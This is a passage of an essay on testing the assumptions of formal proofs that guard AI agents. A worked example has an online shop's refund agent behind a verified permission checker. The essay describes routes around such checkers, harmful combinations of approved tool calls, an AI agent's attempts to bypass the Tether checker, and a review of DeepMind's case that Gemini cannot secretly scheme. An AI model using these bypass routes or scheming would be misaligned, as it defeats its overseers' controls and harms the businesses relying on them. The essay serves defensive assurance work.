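Suppose the engineers could extend the proof to cover the request parser, which would reduce the shim's risk from 0.20 to 0.02. The remaining 0.02 allows for a mistake in the specification of the request format. If extending the proof takes four weeks and the other six go to testing the environment model, the total remaining risk is 0.12, almost exactly the same as with testing alone. If the proof takes longer than about four and a half weeks, testing alone leaves less risk.

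Proving the parser correct becomes the better choice if only very rare inputs trigger its faults, as with the infinite loop in Cedar's validator. With a detection rate of 0.1 for the shim, the best test plan leaves a total of 0.22. Spending all ten weeks on a proof of the parser would leave 0.19, even with nothing else tested. Extending the proof is therefore most attractive for small, stable code with a clear specification, especially if attackers can choose its inputs. A few days of fuzzing beforehand are still worthwhile because they can remove easy faults that would otherwise interrupt the proof. But a proof about the parser cannot establish that the customer records are accurate or that the processor works.

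**Removing or simplifying the component** is the best option whenever the shop can do without it. If the checker accepts amounts only as a whole number of cents, it can never misread a decimal point, and nobody has to retest decimal parsing after each update.

**A redundant check** is the better choice when testing is slow and two copies are unlikely to fail together. Suppose the shop needs two weeks to run every permission check on a second machine, and this removes 80% of the hardware risk. It can then spend the other eight weeks on the shim and environment model and finish with a total risk of 0.10.

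Monitoring in use is the best choice for assumptions that can become false later, such as the assumption that nothing can bypass the checker, since new software might open a way around it. It works only if the first failure is tolerable. Matching a shop's payments with approvals once an hour is reasonable when the likely loss is a few refunds, but a similar monitor could not replace prevention in a nuclear reactor.

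### When to stop fuzzing

So far the detection rate has been a guess. During a fuzzing campaign, engineers can estimate from the results how much more there is to find. Böhme (2018), in *STADS*, borrowed the method from ecologists, who estimate how many species they have missed from the ones they have seen. In software, a "species" can be a branch of the program that some input reaches. The Good-Turing estimate is

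(number of species seen exactly once) / (number of inputs tried).

If a fuzzer has tried a million inputs and 20 branches have each been reached by only one of them, the estimated chance that the next input reaches a new branch is 20 in a million, or one in 50,000. A bug that no input has triggered counts as undiscovered in the same way as an unreached branch. *Assurances in Software Testing* (2018) therefore treats the estimate as an upper bound on the chance that the next input triggers a bug, if the campaign has found none so far. Related formulas forecast how much a longer campaign would discover.

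The bound can be very loose. Lee and Böhme (2025), in *Dependency-aware Residual Risk Analysis*, give the example of a rare input that enters a part of the program with about a thousand branches in a row. That input raises the number of branches seen only once from 4 to 1,021, so after 100 inputs the estimate is 10.21, which cannot be a probability. They instead count the inputs that reached at least one branch seen only once. There are three, so the estimate is 3%. In tests on eight programs, using the older estimate to decide when to stop would have wasted about seven times as much time as using theirs.

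Both estimates assume that the fuzzer always chooses inputs in the same way. Most modern fuzzers instead keep inputs that reach new code and build further ones from them, so their chance of finding a particular error rises as they run. Böhme, Liyanage and Wüstholz (2021), in *Estimating Residual Risk in Greybox Fuzzing*, call this adaptive bias and propose estimators that allow for it. When Lee and Böhme tested one of these, it understated the chance of a new discovery at least a hundredfold on every program, so an engineer who trusted it would have stopped testing much too early. The other estimators they tested overstated the chance, which is the safer error, typically by a factor of 10 to 100.

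Some teams may prefer a simpler rule. In *Extrapolating Coverage Rate in Greybox Fuzzing*, Liyanage, Lee and colleagues mention stopping when the fuzzer reaches fewer than ten new branches in 15 minutes. Microsoft's *Equation of a Fuzzing Curve* compares the cost of more fuzzing with the cost of the vulnerabilities it would prevent. A team could make a similar comparison and stop when another week of fuzzing would remove less risk than the best other use of that week.

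*Evaluating Feedback-Driven Black-Box Processes via Stochastic Modeling and Simulation* (2026) warns that a fuzzer may stop finding anything new because it is stuck in one region of the program, so a lack of new findings is not a sufficient reason to stop testing. Checking for this by switching to a different fuzzer takes little effort. *CAROL* (2026) automates the switching by giving several fuzzers turns on the same program and choosing between them as results come in.

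Running the same fuzzer on more machines soon becomes a poor investment. Böhme and Falk (2020), in *Fuzzing*, studied campaigns on almost 300 programs, with more than four years of processor time. Twice as many machines find the *same* bugs in half the time, but each *additional* bug within a fixed time requires multiplying the number of machines. In their hypothetical example, 25,000 machines have stopped finding bugs, and a hundred times as many find five new ones in a month. An attacker who wants five more after that needs another hundredfold increase, to 250 million machines. (The researchers did not use such numbers of machines. They rescaled the times in their recorded campaigns, which ignores the cost of coordinating machines and so makes extra machines look better than they are.)

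This is also a reason for caution about the shop's model, which gives each assumption a single detection rate. Suppose the shim's fault is equally likely to be easy to find (a rate of 0.9) or hard to find (a rate of 0.1). The average rate is still 0.5, but after 5.2 weeks the remaining risk is 0.061 instead of 0.015. Testing finds the easy faults first, so real risk will usually fall more slowly than the formula predicts.

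### How AI bug finding changes the plan

AI models that read code can find faults that random inputs would almost never trigger, so they can raise detection rates without a huge increase in computing, but not equally for every assumption. Suppose AI makes the shop's software tests five times as fast, but hardware tests still need the same time on real machines. The best plan is then to spend 2.1 weeks on the shim, 3.7 on the environment model, 1.2 on hardware and 2.9 on the proof checker. The total risk falls to 0.055, of which hardware accounts for 0.047. Faster bug finding therefore moves effort towards assumptions that were previously too slow to test, and most of the remaining risk is in assumptions that AI cannot help test faster.

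It also makes old test results less reassuring. In Lean's official kernel, for example, people using newer models found soundness faults within months of an AI-assisted search that had found none. *The Economics of Security Vulnerabilities*, an article by the security vendor AISLE, argues that every gain in AI capability exposes harder bugs, and that automated analysis has therefore never "finished" a program like OpenSSL. AISLE has an interest in that conclusion, but the history of Lean's kernel fits it. Attackers can use the new models too, so the shop should repeat its most important tests whenever a much stronger model becomes available.

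### Reserving time for assumptions nobody listed

The most serious objection to a ranked list is that assumptions missing from it get no testing time. Search theory has the same weakness. Hong proves that, under mild conditions, following the optimal plan for long enough will find the object, provided the searcher initially gave its true location some probability. The plan never assigns any effort to a location that starts with zero probability.

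Stone and colleagues guarded against this in the search for Flight 447. They gave 35% of the initial probability to a map that ignored the evidence from past accidents and drifting bodies and treated every point within 40 nautical miles of the plane's last known position as equally likely. They also thought it odd that nearly six days of searching the surface had found no debris, so they allowed a 70% chance that this search had been ineffective for reasons they did not know.

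The shop can do something similar by adding a fifth row to its table, "something we haven't thought of", and testing it with open-ended red-teaming. The red-teamers' only goal is to obtain a forbidden refund in any way they can, and ideally they have not seen the list. With a weight of 0.10 and a detection rate of 0.15, this row gets 2.3 of the ten weeks. That reduces the total risk, including the fifth row, only from 0.22 to 0.21.

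However, the model counts only the faults that red-teamers find and the shop repairs. A successful attack by an unexpected route also reveals a missing assumption, which the engineers can add to the list and test systematically. Nobody can estimate either number for the fifth row with any confidence, so it is more sensible to reserve a fixed share of the time in advance, perhaps a fifth, than to calculate it from the formula.

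The results of one round can help set the share for the next. If the red-teamers obtain eight forbidden refunds, and three of those each used a route that none of the others used, the Good-Turing estimate is that the next success has about a three-in-eight chance of using a new route. Eight cases are too few for a precise figure, and the red-teamers' attempts are not random samples. But such a result would suggest that the list is far from complete and that the shop should reserve more time in the next round.

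## How can an AI safety case use these tests?

In a safety case, tests of a proof's assumptions belong directly under the claim that the proof applies to the deployed system. This is still a proposal for AI systems, but in 2026 several groups published verified checkers for AI agents along with lists of the checkers' assumptions. Safety engineers also already have methods for recording doubts about an argument.

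### Which parts can rest on a proof?

| Part of the system | What a proof can establish | What it leaves open |
|---|---|---|
| Access rules | The checker approves no request that its rules forbid | Whether the rules are right, and whether every request reaches the checker |
| Isolation software | A kernel such as seL4 keeps programs out of each other's memory | Leaks through timing, misbehaving devices, faulty hardware |
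| Cryptographic records | The code computes each signature as the standard specifies, so that others can detect a changed entry | Whether the system recorded every action, whether the key stayed secret, and whether the cipher is as hard to break as cryptographers believe |
| Some AI-written code | A library such as lean-zip gives back the data it compressed | The unverified parts and the runtime |

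No proof can yet show that a general model will behave well, so a safety case can use proofs for the barriers around a model but needs other evidence about the model itself.

Many agents run commands on a computer, and a command such as "run this script" reveals little about what the script will do. *Tether* (Sistla, Solko-Breslin and colleagues, 2026) describes a checker that runs each command in a disposable copy of the file system and records its requests to the operating system. The checker translates these requests into simple actions such as "copy" or "upload" and compares them with a policy written in Lean. If the policy allows them all, the changes become permanent. The researchers proved seven properties of their policy for action sequences of any length, including that secret data never leaves the local machine.

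The translation into simple actions has no proof, so the researchers tested it. A fuzzer generates a series of file operations and works out which actions the translation should report. It then writes a script that carries out the same operations by randomly chosen means, and compares the checker's decision with the expected one. The researchers also had an AI agent try to get past the checker. The two methods exposed gaps in the unproven layer, and over three versions the agent's success rate fell from 40% to zero.

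This is assumption-targeted testing of a real AI safeguard, but the zero comes from only ten tasks, and a second model discarded any command outside the checker's intended scope. On two benchmarks, the checker stopped all 344 attacks within its scope and wrongly stopped 4.7% of harmless runs, but the researchers had refined the policy on runs from those benchmarks. By their count, 28.2% of the runs in one benchmark and 22.1% in the other need somebody to judge content, which no formal monitor can do. For example, an agent that is allowed to edit a file can put something harmful in it.

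A proof can also depend on a language model in a way that isn't obvious. *NOMOS* (2026), which presents its own verified checker, points out that an earlier system, VeriGuard, proves its policy code correct but uses a language model during operation to turn the agent's data into the values the code checks. The model is then part of the trusted base, and if it fills in the wrong customer, the code will approve the wrong refund even though it was proven correct.

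### How do published cases treat their assumptions?

Developers of verified checkers tend to state their assumptions openly. Sistla and colleagues list the operating system, the tracing software, the file-system layer, the network proxy, the translation, and Lean's kernel, compiler and runtime. Shivakumar and colleagues list, among other things, the Python code that translates policies, the behaviour of the tools, and the people who approve requests. Their checker confirms that an approval exists, but not that the reviewer judged correctly. They also give an example of a failed assumption, in which a tool that did more than its registered description stated was able to delete something without permission. However, the lists don't show which assumptions are most doubtful.

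AI developers' safety cases have so far relied on tests of the model rather than proofs. The most closely examined is Google DeepMind's argument that Gemini 2.5 Pro could not cause severe harm by secretly pursuing goals of its own. Six outside reviewers spent about a day a week on it for three months. *Lessons from External Review of DeepMind's Scheming Inability Safety Case* (2026) credits the case with being unusually explicit about its structure and some of its weaknesses. But the reviewers could not find out whether "the model" included its tools and memory, which of Google's roughly 185,000 employees "internal deployment" covered, or when the argument would stop being valid. They also found unanswered defeaters and reasoning steps with no stated justification.

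One premise was that an AI would need exceptional stealth to cause severe harm, since ordinary oversight stops all but the most skilled people. The reviewers countered with the CrowdStrike failure of July 2024, when a faulty update crashed 8.5 million Windows computers without anyone needing to hide anything. Reviewers should look for counterexamples to the premises of a formal proof in the same way.

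Templates go a little further. One template, for arguing that a model cannot help with cyberattacks, includes eight defeaters and hints for answering them. Barrett and colleagues' 2025 paper on confidence adds a way to rank such defeaters by how likely each is to hold, how much it would damage the argument, and how much work it would take to resolve. This is close to ranking assumptions, although they did not apply it to a proof.

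A company that builds on somebody else's model would benefit from a safety case for the model as a component, but frontier developers do not currently provide one, according to Barrett, Bloomfield and colleagues (2026), in *Understanding as an Explicit and Assessable Component of Frontier AI Safety Decisions*. The online shop would therefore have to treat its model as untrusted, which its permission checker allows.

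The closest match to a full record of assumptions comes from mechanical engineering, in Tan's *Dependable AI-Assisted Engineering* (2026). Tan gives each unit of work a record of its requirement, the formal version of that requirement and its scope, the evidence required, and what to do if the evidence falls short. The record separates doubts about whether the formal version captures the requirement from doubts about whether the checking program is sound. In a trial on the design of part of an aircraft wing, an AI-written program for the part's shape passed all 23 automatic checks. Some calculated stresses also looked acceptable, but the evidence for their accuracy was too weak, so the procedure sent them to an engineer instead of passing them.

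### Tools for recording doubt

*Assurance 2.0* (Bloomfield and Rushby, 2020) introduced a method with three stages. The developers first build a positive case, in which evidence supports each claim step by step. They or others then search systematically for defeaters, which are reasons to doubt the case. Finally, someone must assess the risk from any residual doubts before accepting it.

Barrett and colleagues distinguish three kinds of defeater. Suppose the claim is that the shop's parser reads requests correctly, and the evidence is two million tests without a mismatch.

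- A *rebutting* defeater is evidence against the claim itself, such as a log entry in which the parser read 50.00 as 5,000.
- An *undermining* defeater attacks the evidence. Perhaps the test program never generated an amount with a decimal comma.
- An *undercutting* defeater accepts the evidence but denies that it supports the claim. Perhaps the tests used an old copy of the payment service.

While a defeater is open, the claim it targets counts as unsupported, and so does every claim above it. So one unanswered doubt about the parser leaves the shop's top claim unsupported, however good the proof is.

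Bloomfield and Rushby (2024) note that this method allows a claim to be labelled an "assumption" and each step of reasoning to have a *side-claim*, which states the conditions under which the step is sound. In their 2025 report, they say these conditions are often the main source of doubt. They also separate what a test measured from what the result means. For example, "two million requests produced no mismatch" is a measurement, and concluding from it that "the parser reads live requests correctly" needs a side-claim that the test requests resemble the ones an attacker would send.

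How much a test result should count depends on how likely it would be if the claim were true, compared with how likely it would be if the claim were false. A pass is weak evidence if a faulty parser would usually pass too.

Hawkins, Kelly and colleagues prefer to keep such matters out of the main argument. They propose a *safety argument* for why the system is safe and a separate *confidence argument* for why anyone should believe it. *Integrating confidence and assurance arguments* describes how to mark each claim in the safety argument that one element adequately supports another, so that doubts about that claim can be raised and answered individually. For the shop, the safety argument would stay short enough for a manager to read, and the number of planted faults that the parser tests found would go in the confidence argument. Separate documents can become inconsistent, however, so each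 result still needs a link to the exact step it supports.

Putting a number on the whole argument is much harder. Barrett and colleagues took a fragment with seven uncertain parts and asked how sure they would have to be of each part to be 95% sure of the conclusion. If the parts are independent and equally doubtful, the answer is

*p*⁷ = 0.95, so *p* ≈ 99.3%.

The invented 5% doubt about the shop's refund rules would use up that whole allowance. To estimate the probability that a defeater holds, the researchers questioned 50 copies of a small language model over several rounds. The copies gave seven of the eight defeaters a 62% to 73% probability of holding. Their answers varied little, but the copies aren't 50 independent experts. Tan cites research that found strongly correlated errors even among different language models. For the shop, a list of open defeaters would be more useful than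 a single percentage.

### The permission checker written out

The shop's earlier tree of claims was only about refunds that its policy forbids. With a broader top claim, the fragment looks like this:

- **Claim:** the agent's tool calls cause the shop no unacceptable loss.
  - **Sub-claim 1:** the checker approves no request that its rules forbid. *Evidence: the proof.*
  - **Sub-claim 2:** the six assumptions of that proof hold in the deployed system. *Evidence: the tests below.*
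  - **Sub-claim 3:** approved calls are harmless in combination. *Evidence: searches, red-teaming and limits on losses.*
  - **Side-claim:** nothing relevant changes between approval and payment.

Writing down the side-claim reveals a gap in the list of six. The theorem is about the shop's records at the moment of the check, so if two identical refund requests arrive together, the checker may approve both before either payment is recorded. Shivakumar and colleagues state that the formal results for their own checker assume one call at a time. The shop could test this assumption by sending pairs of simultaneous requests, or remove the problem by making the checker wait for each payment to finish before checking the next request.

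The next two tables form the record for sub-claim 2. All the results are invented.

| Assumption | Test | Tester | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| The rules match what the shop meant | 400 old refund disputes, settled before anyone wrote the rules | Managers who have never seen the formal rules | Six mismatches in the first 200; after repairs, none in the other 200 |
| The parser reads requests correctly | Two million generated requests, compared with the payment service's reading; ten planted faults | An outside fuzzing team | Four mismatches, now repaired; none in the rerun, which caught nine of the planted faults |
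| The records are accurate | 500 orders, compared with the bank's records | The accounts department | One order under the wrong customer |
| Every tool call passes through the checker | Refund attempts by every route the agent can reach, with the checker switched off | A red team that has not seen this table | One open route, now closed; none in the rerun |
| The proof tool and compiler work correctly | A second proof checker; 20 bugs planted in the source code | An engineer from outside the proof team | Both checkers accept the proof; it fails for all 20 bugs |
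| The processor works correctly | Every decision computed on two machines for a month | The hosting company | No disagreement |

| Assumption | Version covered | Expires when | Open defeater |
|---|---|---|---|
| Rules | Refund policy of 1 October | The policy or the rules change | No dispute in the sample involved a gift card |
| Parser | Checker 2.3 and payment service 8.1 | Either program changes | The tests used a copy of the payment service |
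| Records | Database of 12 November | Three months pass | Nobody knows how the wrong entry arose |
| Every call checked | Network settings of 20 November | The agent gets a new tool, or an account or network rule changes | Staff can open a direct route in an emergency |
| Proof tool and compiler | The exact releases used | A new release appears, or someone reports a soundness fault | The two checkers may share a bug |
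| Processor | This server model and firmware | Hardware or firmware changes, or a month passes | Both machines have the same design |

The shop can't finish its case because of the third row. One of the 500 records was wrong, so "the records are accurate" is false as stated. The shop can look for the cause, but it can also make a weaker claim that the evidence supports. One error in 500 random orders gives a 95% upper bound of about 1% on the share of wrong records. If the shop also caps each refund and the total paid per day, it may be able to argue that this error rate causes no unacceptable loss, while openly accepting that some records may be wrong.

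The other rows have limits too. Finding no mismatch in 200 disputes puts an upper bound of 1.5% on the mismatch rate, but only for disputes like those in the sample. Catching nine out of ten planted faults suggests that the parser tests are good, provided that real faults are about as easy to find as planted ones.

### Calls that are harmless only one at a time

Suppose the rules let the agent update a customer's bank details and refund the customer who placed an order. An attacker who gets the agent to change the details and then issue the refund receives somebody else's money. The shop can lose money this way even when all six assumptions are true and the checker correctly approves each call.

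A program can test the assumption that every tool call passes through the checker by searching the ledger for a payment without a matching approval. Any such payment is a counterexample. Before anyone can test the assumption that approved calls are harmless in combination, people who know how fraud works have to decide which outcomes count as harm. Testing single requests, however many, would not reveal the problem, because the harm comes from the combination.

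With six tools, there are also 6¹⁰, or about 60 million, possible sequences of ten calls, even before anyone varies the amounts and names. Shivakumar and colleagues searched every sequence in a small model of an email task. The search visited 66,575 points in less than a second for sequences of up to six events, and 12.3 million in over two and a half minutes for sequences of up to eight.

The evidence for sub-claim 3 therefore has to come from several sources. Fraud staff can list outcomes the shop must avoid, a program can search short sequences for them, and red-teamers can look for outcomes that nobody listed. A daily limit on refunds would reduce losses from any outcomes they all miss.

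Once somebody has identified a harmful combination, a proof may be able to exclude it. The shop could forbid refunds for seven days after a change of bank details and prove that no sequence of approved calls breaks this rule. The proofs by Sistla and colleagues already cover sequences of any length. That combination would come under sub-claim 1, and the proof would have its own assumptions to test, such as that the clock is correct. Sub-claim 3 would still cover combinations that nobody has identified.

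### When to test again

*Clear, Compelling Arguments* criticizes most safety-case work on frontier AI for concentrating on the deployment decision and giving little attention to the rest of the system's life. In established safety engineering, engineers keep updating the case until the system is decommissioned. The expiry conditions in the shop's record help keep the case current, and a list of triggers makes them easier to follow.

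| Change | Effect on the proof | What to retest |
|---|---|---|
| A new or updated language model | None | Routes around the checker; combinations of calls |
| A new tool for the agent | None, unless the rules change | Routes, combinations, the parser, and the description of what the tool does |
| A change to the checker or its rules | Needs redoing | The parser, old disputes, combinations, planted bugs |
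| An update to the payment service | None, unless the formal model of the service changes | The parser comparison; what each answer from the service means |
| A new proof tool or compiler, or a reported soundness fault | Needs rechecking | Planted bugs; compiled code on extreme inputs |
| New processors or firmware | None | Hardware tests; leaks through timing |

The first row matters because the shop may not choose when its model is updated. Lee and colleagues point out that suppliers can update a model without its users' control or even their knowledge. The theorem about the checker still holds after every such update, but a more capable model may find a route or a combination that its predecessor missed, so the earlier red-team results may no longer apply.

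Small rule changes also need care. Shivakumar and colleagues made 67 systematic changes to a policy. Five allowed something forbidden, 22 blocked something useful, and two did both. In another test, they raised an agent's email limit from one to two. The agent could now send a report twice, but a test of existing workflows would have passed because everything the agent could do before still worked.

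Rerunning every test after every change would take a lot of work. In *Towards Continuous Assurance with Formal Verification and Assurance Cases*, Abeywickrama, Fisher and colleagues (2025) propose attaching a monitor to an assumption, so that a violation automatically reopens the claims that depend on it. After a change, their method would sort claims into valid, invalid and uncertain, and use a cost recorded for each piece of evidence to plan its renewal. They have built only the design stage, for an imaginary robot that inspects a nuclear store, so nobody knows yet how well the rest would work. The shop could start with a simpler program that compares the versions in its record with those now running and marks every expired row.

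Google DeepMind's case shows why an expiry condition matters even when the argument hasn't changed. The case rests partly on the model's limited awareness of its own situation. The reviewers point out that such awareness is useful in a product, so developers will be working to improve it, and each improvement weakens the case.

### Who should do the testing?

People who build a safety case want it to succeed, which affects what they look for. Barrett and colleagues recommend three rounds of challenge: by the team, by colleagues who did not work on the case, and by outsiders. The shop's table similarly matches each tester to a likely blind spot. For instance, it assigns the old disputes to managers who have never seen the formal rules.

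Outside testers need access, however. The reviewers of Google DeepMind's case had little contact with the company and had to guess several basic facts. A tester in that position could check a published proof but could not find out whether an agent has a second route to a payment service.

Evaluators who work inside AI companies could fill this gap. By late 2026, both Anthropic and OpenAI had outside evaluators embedded with them. *Lessons from External Review of DeepMind's Scheming Inability Safety Case* mentions that METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI models, has also reviewed Anthropic's risk reports. If either company put its own agents behind a verified checker, embedded evaluators could look for ways around the checker and plant faults to see whether the company's tests catch them. This is a suggestion rather than a description of what they do now.

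The terms of access would affect how much such tests could add to a safety case. If a company can redact the evaluators' reports, it might remove a defeater that readers need to know about. A reasonable compromise would be to publish every assumption, who tested it, the result and its expiry condition, and withhold only details that would help an attacker.

### Can anyone validate a model of the world?

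Some researchers want proofs to cover far more than a permission checker. *Towards Guaranteed Safe AI* (Dalrymple et al., 2024) proposes a framework with three parts. A *world model* describes mathematically how an AI system affects its surroundings, a *safety specification* defines which effects are acceptable, and a *verifier* produces a proof that the system meets the specification according to the world model.

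Advocates of this approach argue that an explicit world model lets people examine the assumptions behind a safety argument. Every such argument depends on beliefs about the world, and outsiders can't examine those beliefs if they exist only in engineers' heads or in their choice of tests. The shop's experience supports this, since its engineers noticed the problem of simultaneous requests only when they wrote down what the argument needed.

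Andrew Dickson (2024) replies in *Limitations on Formal Verification for AI Safety* that a proof is about symbols, and that nobody can validate models of the physical and social world well enough to support strong guarantees about it. For instance, showing that an AI system's advice will harm nobody would require a world model that predicts how people respond to that advice.

The two sides disagree less about narrow components. Advocates accept that a proof is only as good as its world model, and Dickson's objection allows proofs about programs, since a program is made of symbols. The shop's model of its payment service is also small enough to test. The service can give only a few different answers, engineers can check thousands of answers a day against the ledger, and a wrong one does little harm. Models of society can't be tested this way, because nobody can rerun events, a failed test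 may be the disaster itself, and people change their behaviour in response to the system.

A world model can allow for a range of possibilities instead of predicting exactly what will happen, and the proof then covers every possibility in that range. This works when the range is narrow enough to prove something useful, as with a car whose brakes may be anywhere between good and poor. But a model that allows people to react in any way would seldom support a useful proof, and a model that excludes some reactions needs evidence that they won't happen.

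*The Singapore Consensus* (2025), a research agenda drawn up by more than 100 participants from 11 countries, separates verification ("did I build the system right?") from validation ("did I build the right system?"). The dispute is mostly about validation, and the record so far favours caution. Models of processors and of coordination software left out behaviour that mattered, although experts had studied those systems for years and could test them at will. Engineers could give the advocates' position a fair trial on a system of intermediate size, such as a warehouse full of robots, by comparing its world model with events for a year before anyone relied on a proof about the system.
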